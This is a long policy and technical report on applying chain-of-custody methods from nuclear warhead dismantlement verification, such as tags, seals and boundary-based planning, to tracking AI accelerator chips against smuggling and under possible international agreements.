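# Chain of custody for AI chips: applying methods from nuclear warhead dismantlement

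## Chain of custody and the path of an AI chip

Chain of custody is the evidence showing that an item is authentic, where it has been, and that nobody altered or swapped it on the way. Nuclear weapons laboratories have worked on the subject since at least the 1990s, because under a disarmament agreement one state might have to convince another that it had dismantled a warhead. Governments that restrict the trade in artificial intelligence (AI) chips now have a similar problem. An inspector sees an object in one place and, weeks or years later, an object in another. The inspector must decide whether it is the same object in the same condition, without having watched it in between.

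The chips at issue are accelerators, high-end packages such as Nvidia's H100 that companies use to train and run AI models. The other terms come from arms control. A controlled item is anything that an agreement or rule limits or tracks, whether a warhead, an accelerator, or the server or rack around it. The host holds the items and the inspector checks them. Under a treaty, both would normally be states or bodies acting for states. Under export controls, the host may be a cloud company in Malaysia, and the inspector may be a US official or an employee of the chip's designer.

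A tag identifies an item. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's resource page *Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures* uses the term for both applied features and characteristics the item already has; the simplest tag is a serial number or bar code. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container or door. It must leave a permanent and unambiguous record of the entry, but it doesn't have to keep anyone out. Inspectors usually need both. With a tag alone, they cannot rule out that someone emptied the container and closed it again, and a seal is of little use if the host can fit an identical seal to an identical container.

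The two most important kinds of cheating are diversion and substitution. Diversion is the removal of a controlled item from its declared path. In substitution, the cheater also leaves a replica or another item in its place, so that a simple count still comes out right. Chip smugglers have tried substitution. Gregory Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee quotes a press investigation in which smugglers who had notice of an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines.

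### A warhead's path through dismantlement

The most widely used map of the warhead problem comes from the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), which the US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative launched in 2014 and which more than 25 countries had joined by 2017. IPNDV's *Phase I Summary Report* (2017) divides the process into 14 steps:

- **Steps 1–5, before the dismantlement facility.** Crews remove the weapon from its delivery system (1) and store it at the deployed site (2). It travels to long-term storage (3), waits there (4), and travels on to the dismantlement facility (5).
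- **Steps 6–10, inside the facility.** The weapon sits in storage (6) and moves to the dismantlement area (7), where technicians take it apart (8). The separate components move within the facility (9) and go into storage there (10).
- **Steps 11–14, afterwards.** The components travel to other facilities (11), stay in monitored storage (12), move to disposition facilities (13), and reach their final disposition, meaning disposal or civil reuse (14).

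A real program might not follow this order. *Concepts for multilateral verification of reductions in nuclear weapons*, from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), describes the sequence as a conceptual model, not a prescription.

In its first phase, the partnership worked out custody tasks for steps 6 to 10. The host presents the weapon in a sealed container because the weapon's shape and materials are secret. At step 6, inspectors put unique identifiers, tags and seals on the container and measure it for nuclear material and high explosive. The instrument sits behind an information barrier, a device that shows inspectors only a green or red light. At step 7, security rules keep inspectors from watching the container move to the dismantlement area, so they rely on the tags and seals from step 6 and check them again at the entrance.

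Step 8 is the hardest to verify because a warhead goes in, boxes of parts come out, and inspectors are not allowed to see what happens in between. A tag on the warhead's outer container cannot establish the identity of those parts, so the partnership has inspectors verify the room instead. They check its design, monitor its doors, measure the containers that leave, and search afterwards for any nuclear material or explosive left behind. They then tag and seal the new containers, and steps 9 and 10 repeat the earlier pattern. IPNDV concedes that without direct observation nobody can be completely certain that all the material is accounted for, so inspectors have to combine many indirect observations to reach an acceptable level of assurance.

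Where the chain begins also matters, because seals can only show that a container's contents have not changed since the inspector applied them. If the container at step 6 held a dummy, perfect seals would establish that the same dummy reached step 8. Inspectors therefore take measurements at the start of the chain, and some designs start the chain earlier. *Transparency in nuclear warhead dismantlement* (1996), a conference paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Pantex weapons plant and a contractor, proposed a "limited chain of custody" that would follow a warhead from the day the government declared it excess until its fissile material was in storage.

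Nobody has yet done any of this under a treaty. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, now lapsed, required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy missiles under inspection but let each side remove the nuclear device first. IPNDV noted in 2017 that verification under existing agreements had largely dealt with delivery vehicles, not warheads. That still appears to be true in late 2026. New START, the last treaty to limit US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. Its inspectors counted warheads on missiles but did not follow any to dismantlement. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires any nuclear-armed member to eliminate its arsenal, as a paper from the Toda Peace Institute explains, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

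Practical experience therefore comes from research and exercises. According to Hiroshima for Peace, France and Germany ran trials called NuDiVe within the partnership in 2019 and 2022, simulating the inspection of a dismantlement behind closed doors. Such trials can show that a procedure is workable, but they are weaker evidence that it would catch cheating by a government with years to prepare.

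### An accelerator's path from wafer to scrap

A warhead normally belongs to the state for its whole life, whereas an accelerator changes owner several times and changes physical form at least as often. The usual path is as follows, though some firms combine or skip stages.

| Stage | Physical form | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Processor dies on a silicon wafer | Foundry, most often TSMC in Taiwan |
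| Packaging | Dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory in one package | Foundry or packaging contractor |
| Module or board | Package on a circuit board with its power supply parts | Contract manufacturer |
| Server | Often eight accelerators in one chassis, with ordinary processors and network cards | Server maker, such as Supermicro or Dell |
| Rack | Servers or trays in one cabinet, with dozens of accelerators | Server maker or integrator |
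| Distribution | Crates of servers or whole racks | Distributor, reseller, freight company |
| Data center | Working equipment | Cloud company or other operator |
| Repair | A faulty module, board or server | Operator, server maker or repair depot |
| Resale | Used servers or loose modules | Broker, then a new operator |
| Scrap | Dead boards and fragments | Recycler |

In an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) said that the company whose name is on a chip may hold it only briefly. Designers often do not sell to the final user, so an accelerator may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, and each transaction gives smugglers an opportunity. Most of the chips are also made outside the United States, which makes it harder for US police to notice a diversion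 or step in.

Diversion can begin at the first stage. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, covers the allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. If that is right, the foundry delivered the chips to the customers that ordered them, but those customers hid that they were buying for Huawei. Tags and seals would not have revealed the diversion, because each shipment would have reached its declared customer intact.

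Several points on a chip's path resemble step 8 of the 14 steps. Packaging, board assembly, server assembly and repair each turn one object into another, and a label on the old outer surface may not survive the change. Shipping and storage resemble steps 3 to 7, where the item should stay closed and unaltered. This comparison is an analogy and not a published finding, since the IPNDV wrote its scheme only for weapons. Chips are easier in one respect, because factory staff know that a new die is genuine when they have just made it and can record its identity immediately, whereas a warhead inspector starts with a closed box and a host's declaration.

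The harder problem is the number of chips. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, companies used to track sensitive production by having employees watch the run at the factory, follow the chips to their destination, and account for every sealed crate. This is a form of chain of custody, but it is expensive, open to abuse by the employees doing the watching, and hard to extend to millions of chips.

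Inspectors also need a record of where each item should be to compare with what they find. Without one, they can't tell that an item is missing. According to *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a primary weakness of US enforcement was that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, had no reliable way of knowing where chips were supposed to be.

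### Smugglers and states

People who propose tracking chips have two different purposes in mind, and a method that serves one may fail at the other.

One purpose is enforcing a single country's export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The opponent is a broker, a shell company or a dishonest reseller. US law binds the chip designers and many of the server makers, so the government can compel their help. It can also act in secret. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays a Reuters report that US authorities had hidden location trackers in shipments they thought likely to be diverted. The government can also accept partial success. Feldgoise described the goal as finding and breaking up large smuggling rings, since stopping every chip would be impossible. The main handicap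 is that chips pass through other countries. Washington had to ask Malaysia to monitor each Nvidia shipment arriving there, according to remarks by the Malaysian trade minister reported in Fortune (2025). The Chip Security Act, which Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, described in November as under negotiation in the annual defense bill, serves this purpose.

The other purpose is verifying an agreement between states, such as a cap on the number of accelerators each may run. No such agreement exists, but this is the kind of verification that warhead methods were developed for. The host would be a government that may itself want to cheat. It controls the buildings, the customs service and the guards. It can have a national laboratory work on copying a seal, and if it has chip factories, it can make accelerators that never enter the declared chain. Hidden trackers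 are of little use because the host would refuse, or search for, any device it had not examined. The inspector would worry that the host had tampered with the device during that examination, so treaty equipment has to satisfy both sides.

Even the warhead literature has not fully covered the case of an inspected state that tries to cheat. IPNDV assumed in its basic scenario that the inspected state would comply fully and cooperate, though it still listed measures against diversion and tampering.

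It can be hard to tell smugglers from state actors. In 2023, CNAS judged that independent entrepreneurs, more than state-backed networks, were driving Chinese chip smuggling, but expected more organized efforts as AI became more important to the Chinese state. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald 2026) reports that the US government suspects an executive of Megaspeed, a large Singaporean buyer of Nvidia servers, of having been a Chinese spy. Although this is a suspicion about only one person, it suggests that a tracking system designed only with petty resellers in mind could face a better-equipped opponent.

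### Smuggling routes and estimates

The known routes to China run mostly through ordinary commerce. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, identifies three from procurement, trade and company records. In the first, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of larger contracts with suppliers that had few credentials. In the second, 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. In the third, ownership is opaque, and an importer that appears to be Southeast Asian may have real owners with ties to China.

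The cases in court involve larger quantities than those documented above. In March 2026, US prosecutors announced the arrest of a Supermicro cofounder on charges of masterminding a $2.5 billion scheme to send the company's servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty (Fortune, 2026). Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found in customs data that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. This gap is consistent with smuggling, though it does not show what was shipped.

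Estimates of the number of AI chips smuggled into China have risen steeply. CNAS's best guess for 2023 was hundreds of chips, possibly the low thousands. For 2024, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated 10,000 to several hundred thousand, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025). Part of their evidence was a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings. Sellers' claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS (2025) called that figure patchy and likely unreliable.

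Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the fullest attempt so far to estimate the total, and it uses two methods. The first starts with alleged diversions reported in indictments and journalism, about 157,000 chips, then discounts for false allegations and failed deliveries and scales up for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of gray-market sellers in China by the volume each might handle. Blending the two estimates gave a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, H100-equivalents are calculated by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of an H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The table gives Epoch AI's medians with 90% intervals.

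| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The estimates in these rows are not fully independent, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its seller numbers for that year from CNAS. The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected, which nobody has measured for chips. Epoch AI assumed a median of 25%, within a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

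A widely used figure is that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner gave it in CSET's newsletter in October 2026 and credited it only to "one estimate". The most likely source is Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000, which is also a number of chips and covers the same two years. ChinaTalk's 452,000 is closer to 450,000, but it is a measure of computing power and corresponds to 378,000 chips. If Epoch AI is the source, the figure is the middle of a range from about 211,000 to nearly 1.1 million.

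These totals exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Renting these chips is generally legal, and Megaspeed rented out many servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and others. A perfect chain of custody would have shown every one of those servers in its declared place.

It is disputed whether all of them stayed there. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, Grunewald writes, it found about 86,000 and could not find the other 50,000. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had accounted for "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, but it did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed denies any smuggling. Even a complete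 second count would not show where the 50,000 chips were during the first.

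## Mapping the route and choosing where to check

Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed began after most of the chips had arrived. A planned chain of custody sets out in advance where inspectors will check an item and what they will use to check it. *Boundary-Based Approach to Chain of Custody* (Krementz, Cunningham and colleagues, 2023) describes one systematic way to plan this for warheads. The method comes from the US-UK Infrastructure Monitoring Working Group, in which American nuclear laboratories work with Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. Planners break the route into separate processes, identify the walls or containers around the item during each one, and decide which of them need checking.

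### Five steps for a warhead plant

Planners first list what each side requires. The host wants to protect design secrets, follow its safety rules and keep its plant running. The inspector wants to detect anyone opening, moving or altering a warhead without permission, and any tampering with the inspection equipment. Planners then identify the processes of interest, the operations during which those requirements apply. Krementz and colleagues warn that errors in these two steps grow later on. For example, if the map omits a back corridor, nobody will assign a camera to it.

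The third step classifies each process as static, transit or dynamic. In a static process, such as storage, the item's location, container and parts all stay the same. In a transit process, the item moves to another room or building, but its container stays closed. In a dynamic process, the item stays in the same location while its container or parts change. The group further divides dynamic processes by whether workers change only the container, remove non-nuclear parts, or remove the nuclear material.

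In the fourth step, planners look for boundaries, which come in the same three kinds. A static boundary is fixed and solid, like a storeroom with one door. A transit boundary, such as a container or a trailer, is also solid but travels with the item. People and objects can pass through a dynamic boundary, which may be just an area watched by cameras or a laser curtain. In the fifth step, planners assign measures to the boundaries. Locks and seals suit storerooms and containers. Dynamic boundaries need video, radiation measurements, or portal monitors, which examine whatever passes through a doorway.

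Dynamic processes are the hardest to cover because the usual evidence is unavailable. Workers have to break the container's seal to do their job, and the boundary can't stay closed because tools and harmless parts go in and out all day. Inspectors usually have to wait outside, as at step 8 of the IPNDV scheme, but monitoring what crosses the boundary makes theft likely to be noticed. A portal monitor can distinguish nuclear from non-nuclear objects, and a camera on a room's only exit can record the number and size of the containers that leave.

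The group tried the method on an imaginary "Plant Within a Plant", a disassembly area cordoned off from the rest of a weapons plant. Inspectors could enter the area but not the rooms where technicians took weapons apart, and they saw nothing of the plant's ordinary production. So the planners had to place their checks around the closed rooms and on the containers going in and out. One lesson was to finish the process map before discussing equipment. These case studies tested whether the diagrams were useful to planners. Nobody played a host trying to remove a component, so the studies did not test whether the checks would catch cheating.

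### The method applied to an accelerator

Krementz and colleagues suggest that their process categories may suit other operations, but no published work appears to have applied them to chips. The table below is an untested extrapolation from the warhead method.

| Stage | Process type | Available boundary | Suitable measure | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer fabrication | Dynamic | Factory walls and exits | Count wafers in and out, by product | Other products share the machines and exits |
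| Wafer shipment | Transit | Closed wafer carrier | Seal and count at both ends | The number of working dies may still be unknown |
| Packaging and testing | Dynamic | Packaging hall | Match dies and memory received to packages, rejects and stock | Plant can write off working packages as rejects |
| Board and server assembly | Dynamic | Assembly hall | Record which package goes into which server, then seal the chassis | Swaps before the chassis closes |
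| Rack assembly | Dynamic (container only) | Server chassis, assembly hall | Check chassis seals and link each server to its rack | Replica servers |
| Freight | Transit | Crate or truck | Check seals and counts at dispatch and arrival | A whole crate can disappear with its seal intact |
| Warehouse | Static | Crate, locked room | Seal checks and door cameras | Resellers open crates to split orders |
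| Data center operation | Largely static | Chassis, rack, hall | Chassis seals, watched exits, sample checks | Maintenance staff open the chassis |
| Repair | Dynamic | Workshop | Match each part removed to its replacement | A working part can leave labeled as faulty |
| Resale | Transit, sometimes dynamic | Crate | Buyer confirms identities on arrival | Brokers split servers into loose modules |
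| Scrap | Dynamic | Destruction room | Identify parts, then watch their destruction | Fragments may not show which chips they came from |

The contents of a crate should not change during shipping, so a seal can reveal tampering. However, the seal can only be inspected if the crate arrives, so someone has to expect it at the other end. In export control, the main existing check is paperwork. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how an auditor could take a random sample of chips and compare export licenses, invoices and air waybills with carrier tracking data and warehouse receipts. The paper rates the method's effectiveness as low because companies can forge documents or hide behind complicated ownership. Following every sale would also be impractical, since the few large distributors sell mostly through small resellers scattered around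 the world.

Ping-based location verification works by timing a chip's replies to trusted servers. As Avellar and Grunewald point out, it starts working only when the chip is installed and connected to a network, so it would miss a diversion on the way. Physical seals could therefore add most to electronic methods during freight and warehousing.

Operation is only "largely" static because servers stay in place for years but sometimes need repairs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators at a US supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a data center with 100,000 accelerators would replace about 450 a year, or slightly more than one a day. Staff would also open servers to fix power supplies and network cards. An inspector who seals every chassis will therefore find some broken seals on every visit, and needs a record that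 explains each one.

### Handing over identity

At the dynamic stages before freight, each assembly step can hide the label on the previous component. Packaging may cover a mark on the die, and a heat sink may cover the package's number once workers mount the package on a board. The board then goes into a server, and the server into a rack. At each of these four steps, someone has to record which smaller object went into which larger one while both labels are still readable.

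Small errors in these records add up. If each of the four steps links the wrong objects once in a thousand times, about 4,000 packages in a million end up with a false history. Most of these would be clerical mistakes, but a smuggler could use them as an innocent explanation for a missing chip.

Inspectors who check only the outermost identity, such as a server's serial number, can miss a substitution. In the 2026 Supermicro case, according to Avellar and Grunewald, prosecutors allege that the defendants put manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers on non-working replica servers to stand in for equipment already shipped to China. An inspector comparing serial numbers against a list would have found nothing missing. An identity inside the die, such as a device key, would survive all four handovers, but an inspector can read it only when the chip has power.

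Assembly has one advantage over dismantlement in that an inspector can identify each part before it is enclosed in the server. The best time to check is therefore just before workers close the server, because a seal applied then can keep the result valid through freight and storage.

### Counting chips at the factory

All of this assumes that every chip enters the records. If a factory makes 100,000 accelerators and reports 95,000, every later check can succeed while 5,000 chips go somewhere else.

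There are few factories to watch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that fewer than 20 plants fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging these chips need, and that only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make high-bandwidth memory.

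An inspector could start counting at the fab or at the packaging plant. A fab may make phone processors with the same machines, so an inspector would learn little about accelerators from a total for all wafers. The inspector would need to know which design was on each wafer, and customers may regard that as a trade secret. An accelerator is easier to recognize at the packaging plant, where workers join a large processor to its memory stacks. But a count that begins there would miss any dies diverted on the way from the fab. Counting at both places and comparing the results is safer.

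At the packaging plant, the count is a simple balance:

*dies received = dies in finished packages + dies in rejects + increase in stock*

The same equation holds for memory stacks. Suppose each package takes two processor dies and eight memory stacks, and the plant receives 200,000 dies and 800,000 stacks, enough for at most 100,000 packages. If the plant declares 95,000 good packages and 4,000 rejects, the inspector should find parts for another 1,000 packages in the storeroom.

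Rejects are the weak point because the plant could sell 3,000 working packages, list them among the 4,000 rejects, and still balance its books. A sudden rise in rejects would be suspicious, but new products often have high failure rates at first, and manufacturers keep those rates secret. Inspectors would do better to have the plant store its rejects until they have counted them, tested a sample, and watched their destruction.

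Counting memory as well as processors makes records harder to falsify, because a different company usually supplies the memory and keeps its own delivery records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader comparison of records. Manufacturers would declare their output to an international registry, and auditors would check the declarations against fab logs, customs documents and large cloud companies' purchases. Some audits would be unannounced.

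No published trial appears to have tested a count like this against a plant trying to cheat. Even an accurate count would show only how many chips exist and who ordered them. For example, it would have included the chips Huawei allegedly obtained from TSMC, but listed them under the names of the front companies.

Counting new chips also misses those already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. For all chips already in use, the chain of custody would have to begin as it does for a warhead, with the holder declaring them and inspectors checking the declaration.

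### Baker's scheme and later proposals

The most detailed attempt to apply nuclear inspection methods at each stage is an appendix to Baker (2023), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Baker offers it as evidence that reliable verification is possible, not as a policy recommendation. He imagines a treaty that requires states to report every cutting-edge AI chip and every machine that makes them. States may keep data center chips only in certain kinds of facility, or in transit for a limited time.

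Baker considers three ways of making chips in secret and proposes measures against each:

- **A declared fab under-reports its output.** Instruments on the production line, or on its power supply, measure how much it makes. Inspectors also check its purchases of materials and monitor what leaves the site.
- **A declared fab contains undeclared machines.** Inspectors search for the machines and compare the building with its plans to find hidden rooms. They also check purchases and watch the gates for machine parts coming in and chips going out.
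- **A state builds a secret fab.** Intelligence agencies look for signs of construction, and inspectors monitor the sales of companies that supply fabs. They can demand a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspect site that the state has not declared.

After chips leave the factory, the scheme relies on cameras, GPS devices in vehicles, and inspections of randomly chosen chips at data centers and warehouses. Inspectors would also watch the destruction of old chips.

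The methods at the fab are the newest and least developed. Baker does not say what the instruments on the production line would look like. One possibility is to estimate the number of wafers by counting a lithography machine's exposures and dividing by the number each wafer needs. The instrument would also have to identify the design without revealing it, much as an information barrier does for a warhead. In his cost estimates, Baker assumes that inspectors can verify a fab's output without interrupting production. That may be right, but nobody has demonstrated it.

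Monitoring the gates, which arms controllers call perimeter portal monitoring, has a stronger record. Scher and Thiergart cite the START treaty on US and Soviet strategic weapons as a precedent. The method is easier with missiles, though, because a missile can leave a factory only on a large vehicle, while an accelerator package fits in a coat pocket. Chips also emit no radiation that guards could detect, so guards would need X-ray machines or searches. The method could still detect someone removing thousands of chips in crates, but it would be much less reliable against employees who each took a few.

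Purchase records, by contrast, can reveal a large secret program but lack precision. If inspectors can estimate the materials needed per wafer only to within 3%, a fab making a million accelerators a year could hide up to 30,000 of them. Memory stacks are better to track than gases or chemicals because inspectors can count them and each package needs a fixed number.

Whether errors of this size matter depends on the agreement. For his cost estimates, Baker assumed that a serious violation would need 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty, would forbid keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Two ordinary servers hold 16 H100s. The limit is a precaution, since 16 chips could not train a leading AI model.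 But a production count accurate enough to detect a violation of the size Baker assumed could still miss hundreds of clusters that this treaty would prohibit.

Later proposals generally say less about how to check a fab. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight from 2024 and 2025 and found that six would track chip production but only three included fab inspections. Their classification is rough, since Al Ramiah and colleagues also call for fab inspections but are not among the three. Even so, the literature has given more attention to registries than to the evidence that would go into them.

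Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new AI chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation, and halting production at any fab that inspectors could not track. They consider this technically sufficient today, partly because governments could stop all production if tracking failed. Stopping production would depend on political will, which they leave out of their analysis, and would not recover chips that had already gone missing.

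They do improve on Baker's scheme by naming the steps between the fab and the data center. His list of sites covers suppliers, fabs, storage, data centers, transit and destruction, but has no separate entry for packaging, server assembly or repair, the dynamic stages on the map above where identities change. Sample inspections might eventually reveal the theft of a chip during server assembly, because it would be missing from its declared data center, but only if someone had recorded the chip at the fab under an identity that survived packaging.

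### Are there really five layers?

Baker concludes that his scheme has at least five layers of defense against a state that tries to hold many AI chips at undeclared places. He counts at least two layers against each way of getting the chips there, at least two more against storing and using them there, and human sources, such as whistleblowers, as the fifth. He thinks some of these layers could detect at least 90% of attempts. That figure is his judgment and does not come from trials with chips.

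How much five layers help depends on whether they fail independently. Two independent layers that each catch 90% of attempts would together miss one attempt in 100. If there were also a 10% chance that a single flaw disabled both, they would miss about 11 in 100. Adding three more layers with the same flaw would hardly help, since all five together would still miss about 10 in 100.

Several of Baker's measures share weaknesses. Line instruments, gate monitors and cameras would all stand on the host's premises, use its electricity, and perhaps send data through the same equipment. A national laboratory that learned to falsify one data stream might be able to falsify the others. Sample inspections give no protection against unrecorded production, because inspectors pick chips from the registry and will never ask for one that is not on it. Challenge inspections need a tip, so they add little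 if intelligence has found nothing suspicious. Satellites can supply tips, but Koopmanschap and Barten report that these may miss sites below about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s.

Baker's later work is more cautious about some of the same tools. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats data center cameras, checks of building plans, satellite images and searches for hidden clusters as only "supplementary", on the grounds that they are too limited in scope or that a determined state could clearly get around them. This group includes most of the measures Baker listed in 2023 against chips already at undeclared sites. Checking the custody of random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction, remains one of the main mechanisms. Whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence now count as three separate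 layers.

Baker and colleagues also explain why the total number of layers can be misleading. A state that wants to cheat needs only one route and will choose the one where it is least likely to be caught, so a system is roughly as strong as its weakest route. Layers should therefore be counted separately for each route.

It makes sense to group the evidence that a fab is under-reporting its output by source. Instruments, gate monitors and production logs come from the plant. Records of memory deliveries and material sales come from other companies. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies provide a third kind of evidence. The route therefore has about three independent layers of checks. That is still useful protection, because a cheat would have to corrupt the plant's data, persuade its suppliers to lie and keep its own staff quiet.

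A smuggler or a single dishonest company should find it hard to defeat all three sources together. A government with its own fabs, memory makers and packaging plants is a much harder case, because it could order all of them to keep matching false records. The inspector could then rely only on people willing to talk and on equipment at the plant that the host had not managed to spoof.

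## Giving each item an identity that cannot be copied or moved

Even an accurate factory count is of little use later unless inspectors can recognize each chip when they see it again. Arms control researchers had the same problem with mobile missiles, which look alike. *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* (Fetter and Garwin, 1989) proposed giving the host exactly as many tags as the treaty allowed weapons. The limit then becomes a ban on untagged weapons, so a single untagged missile is evidence of a violation even if inspectors don't know how many missiles the host owns.

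### Nine requirements for a tag

Fetter and Garwin listed nine requirements for any tagging system:

1. The host cannot copy a tag without detection. Otherwise it could make counterfeits to cover weapons above the limit.
2. The host cannot spoof the reader, for example by relaying its signal to a genuine tag somewhere else.
3. The host cannot secretly move a tag from one item to another.
4. The tag does not help the inspector locate weapons in real time, which would make them easier to attack.
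5. The tag reveals only the information that verification requires.
6. The system is very reliable and rarely gives false alarms.
7. The tag does not interfere with the item's normal operation.
8. The tag survives every environment the item will meet, along with some rough handling.
9. The system is affordable. Fetter and Garwin thought a few percent of the weapon's cost might be acceptable for hardware.

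Laboratories still use this list. DeLand, Glaser and colleagues (2017) started from it in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* when they redesigned the buddy tag, which is not attached to its item and so relaxes the rule against moving tags.

Most of the requirements apply to accelerators with little change. Location is an exception, because a government enforcing export controls wants to know where the chips are. States in a treaty might still object to a tag that broadcast the location of their data centers. Cost should be manageable. For an accelerator priced at $30,000, 2% is $600, far more than a photograph or a patch of resin costs, although inspectors' time could use up that amount.

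Fetter and Garwin also considered which part of a weapon to tag. A permanent tag on a tank's fender would be nearly useless, since the host could unbolt the fender and attach it to one tank after another while moving them into hiding. They preferred to tag the turret, which is valuable and hard to swap. The package that holds an accelerator's processor and memory is the equivalent of the turret. A server's sheet-metal chassis is more like the fender, but it is the easiest place to put a label.

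### Random particles in clear resin

Sandia National Laboratories developed the reflective particle tag to identify individual missiles under a treaty. Tolk (1992), in *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components*, explains the reasoning, which he credits to his colleague Don Bauder. A forger with the right equipment can reproduce any pattern made to a design, as counterfeiters had recently done with credit card holograms. Forgers can also copy surface features and flat patterns, however complicated. The hardest pattern to copy is a three-dimensional one produced by a random process.

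The tag works as follows:

1. The inspector mixes small, shiny crystals of hematite, an iron ore, into a clear resin, spreads the mixture on the item, and hardens it with ultraviolet light.
2. A reader with a camera photographs the tag under one light at a time, each at a fixed angle. Under each light, only the crystal faces that happen to be tilted the right way shine back at the camera, so the picture looks like a starry sky.
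3. The inspector keeps these pictures as the reference.
4. On a later visit, the inspector returns the reader to the same position, within about a millimeter, and takes the pictures again. Software then compares the two sets.

A forger would have to put thousands of crystals in the right places and at the right tilts. Gonzales, Wang and colleagues found in *Reflective Particle Tag for Arms Control and Safeguards Authentication* (2009) that moving the light by 90 degrees changed the picture as much as replacing the whole tag, so a copy that looked right with the light in one position would probably fail when the light was moved.

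The resin also makes the tag hard to move, because it should grip so firmly that the tag breaks into small pieces if someone tries to peel it off. In *Automated Reflective Particle Tag System for Physical Authentication*, Merkle, Horak and colleagues (2010) tested a newer epoxy version on circuit board material, and the samples broke inside the tag before they came off the board. They also tried the original resin on computer chips, but measured only how well it stuck.

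These results are encouraging for accelerators, but heat could be a problem. The original resin begins to soften at about 50°C, and parts of a busy AI server run hotter. Merkle and colleagues found that the tag still held at 71°C, but did not report whether the crystals stayed in place through years of heating and cooling. Even a small shift could make a genuine tag fail. An inspector would do better to put the tag on a cool edge of the board, or to have someone develop a more heat-resistant resin first.

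Another weakness, which Gonzales and colleagues acknowledged, is that their software could confirm a tag's identity but could not detect whether someone had altered a small part of it. To find such alterations, Tolk recommended using a hand microscope and, where the treaty allowed it, removing a few tags at random for laboratory analysis. He also wrote that the tag had been through extensive adversarial analysis, but he gave no results.

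### Fingerprints already in the material

An intrinsic identifier uses a random feature that the item already has, so there is no separate tag to peel off.

Argonne National Laboratory identified items by their surface texture. *Plastic-Casting Intrinsic-Surface Unique Identifier* (Palm and De Volpi, 1995) describes pressing a strip of acetone-softened plastic onto about a square centimeter of the item, where it hardens into a cast of the microscopic scratches. A laboratory then photographs the cast with an electron microscope at about 5,000 times magnification and compares it with a cast from an earlier visit.

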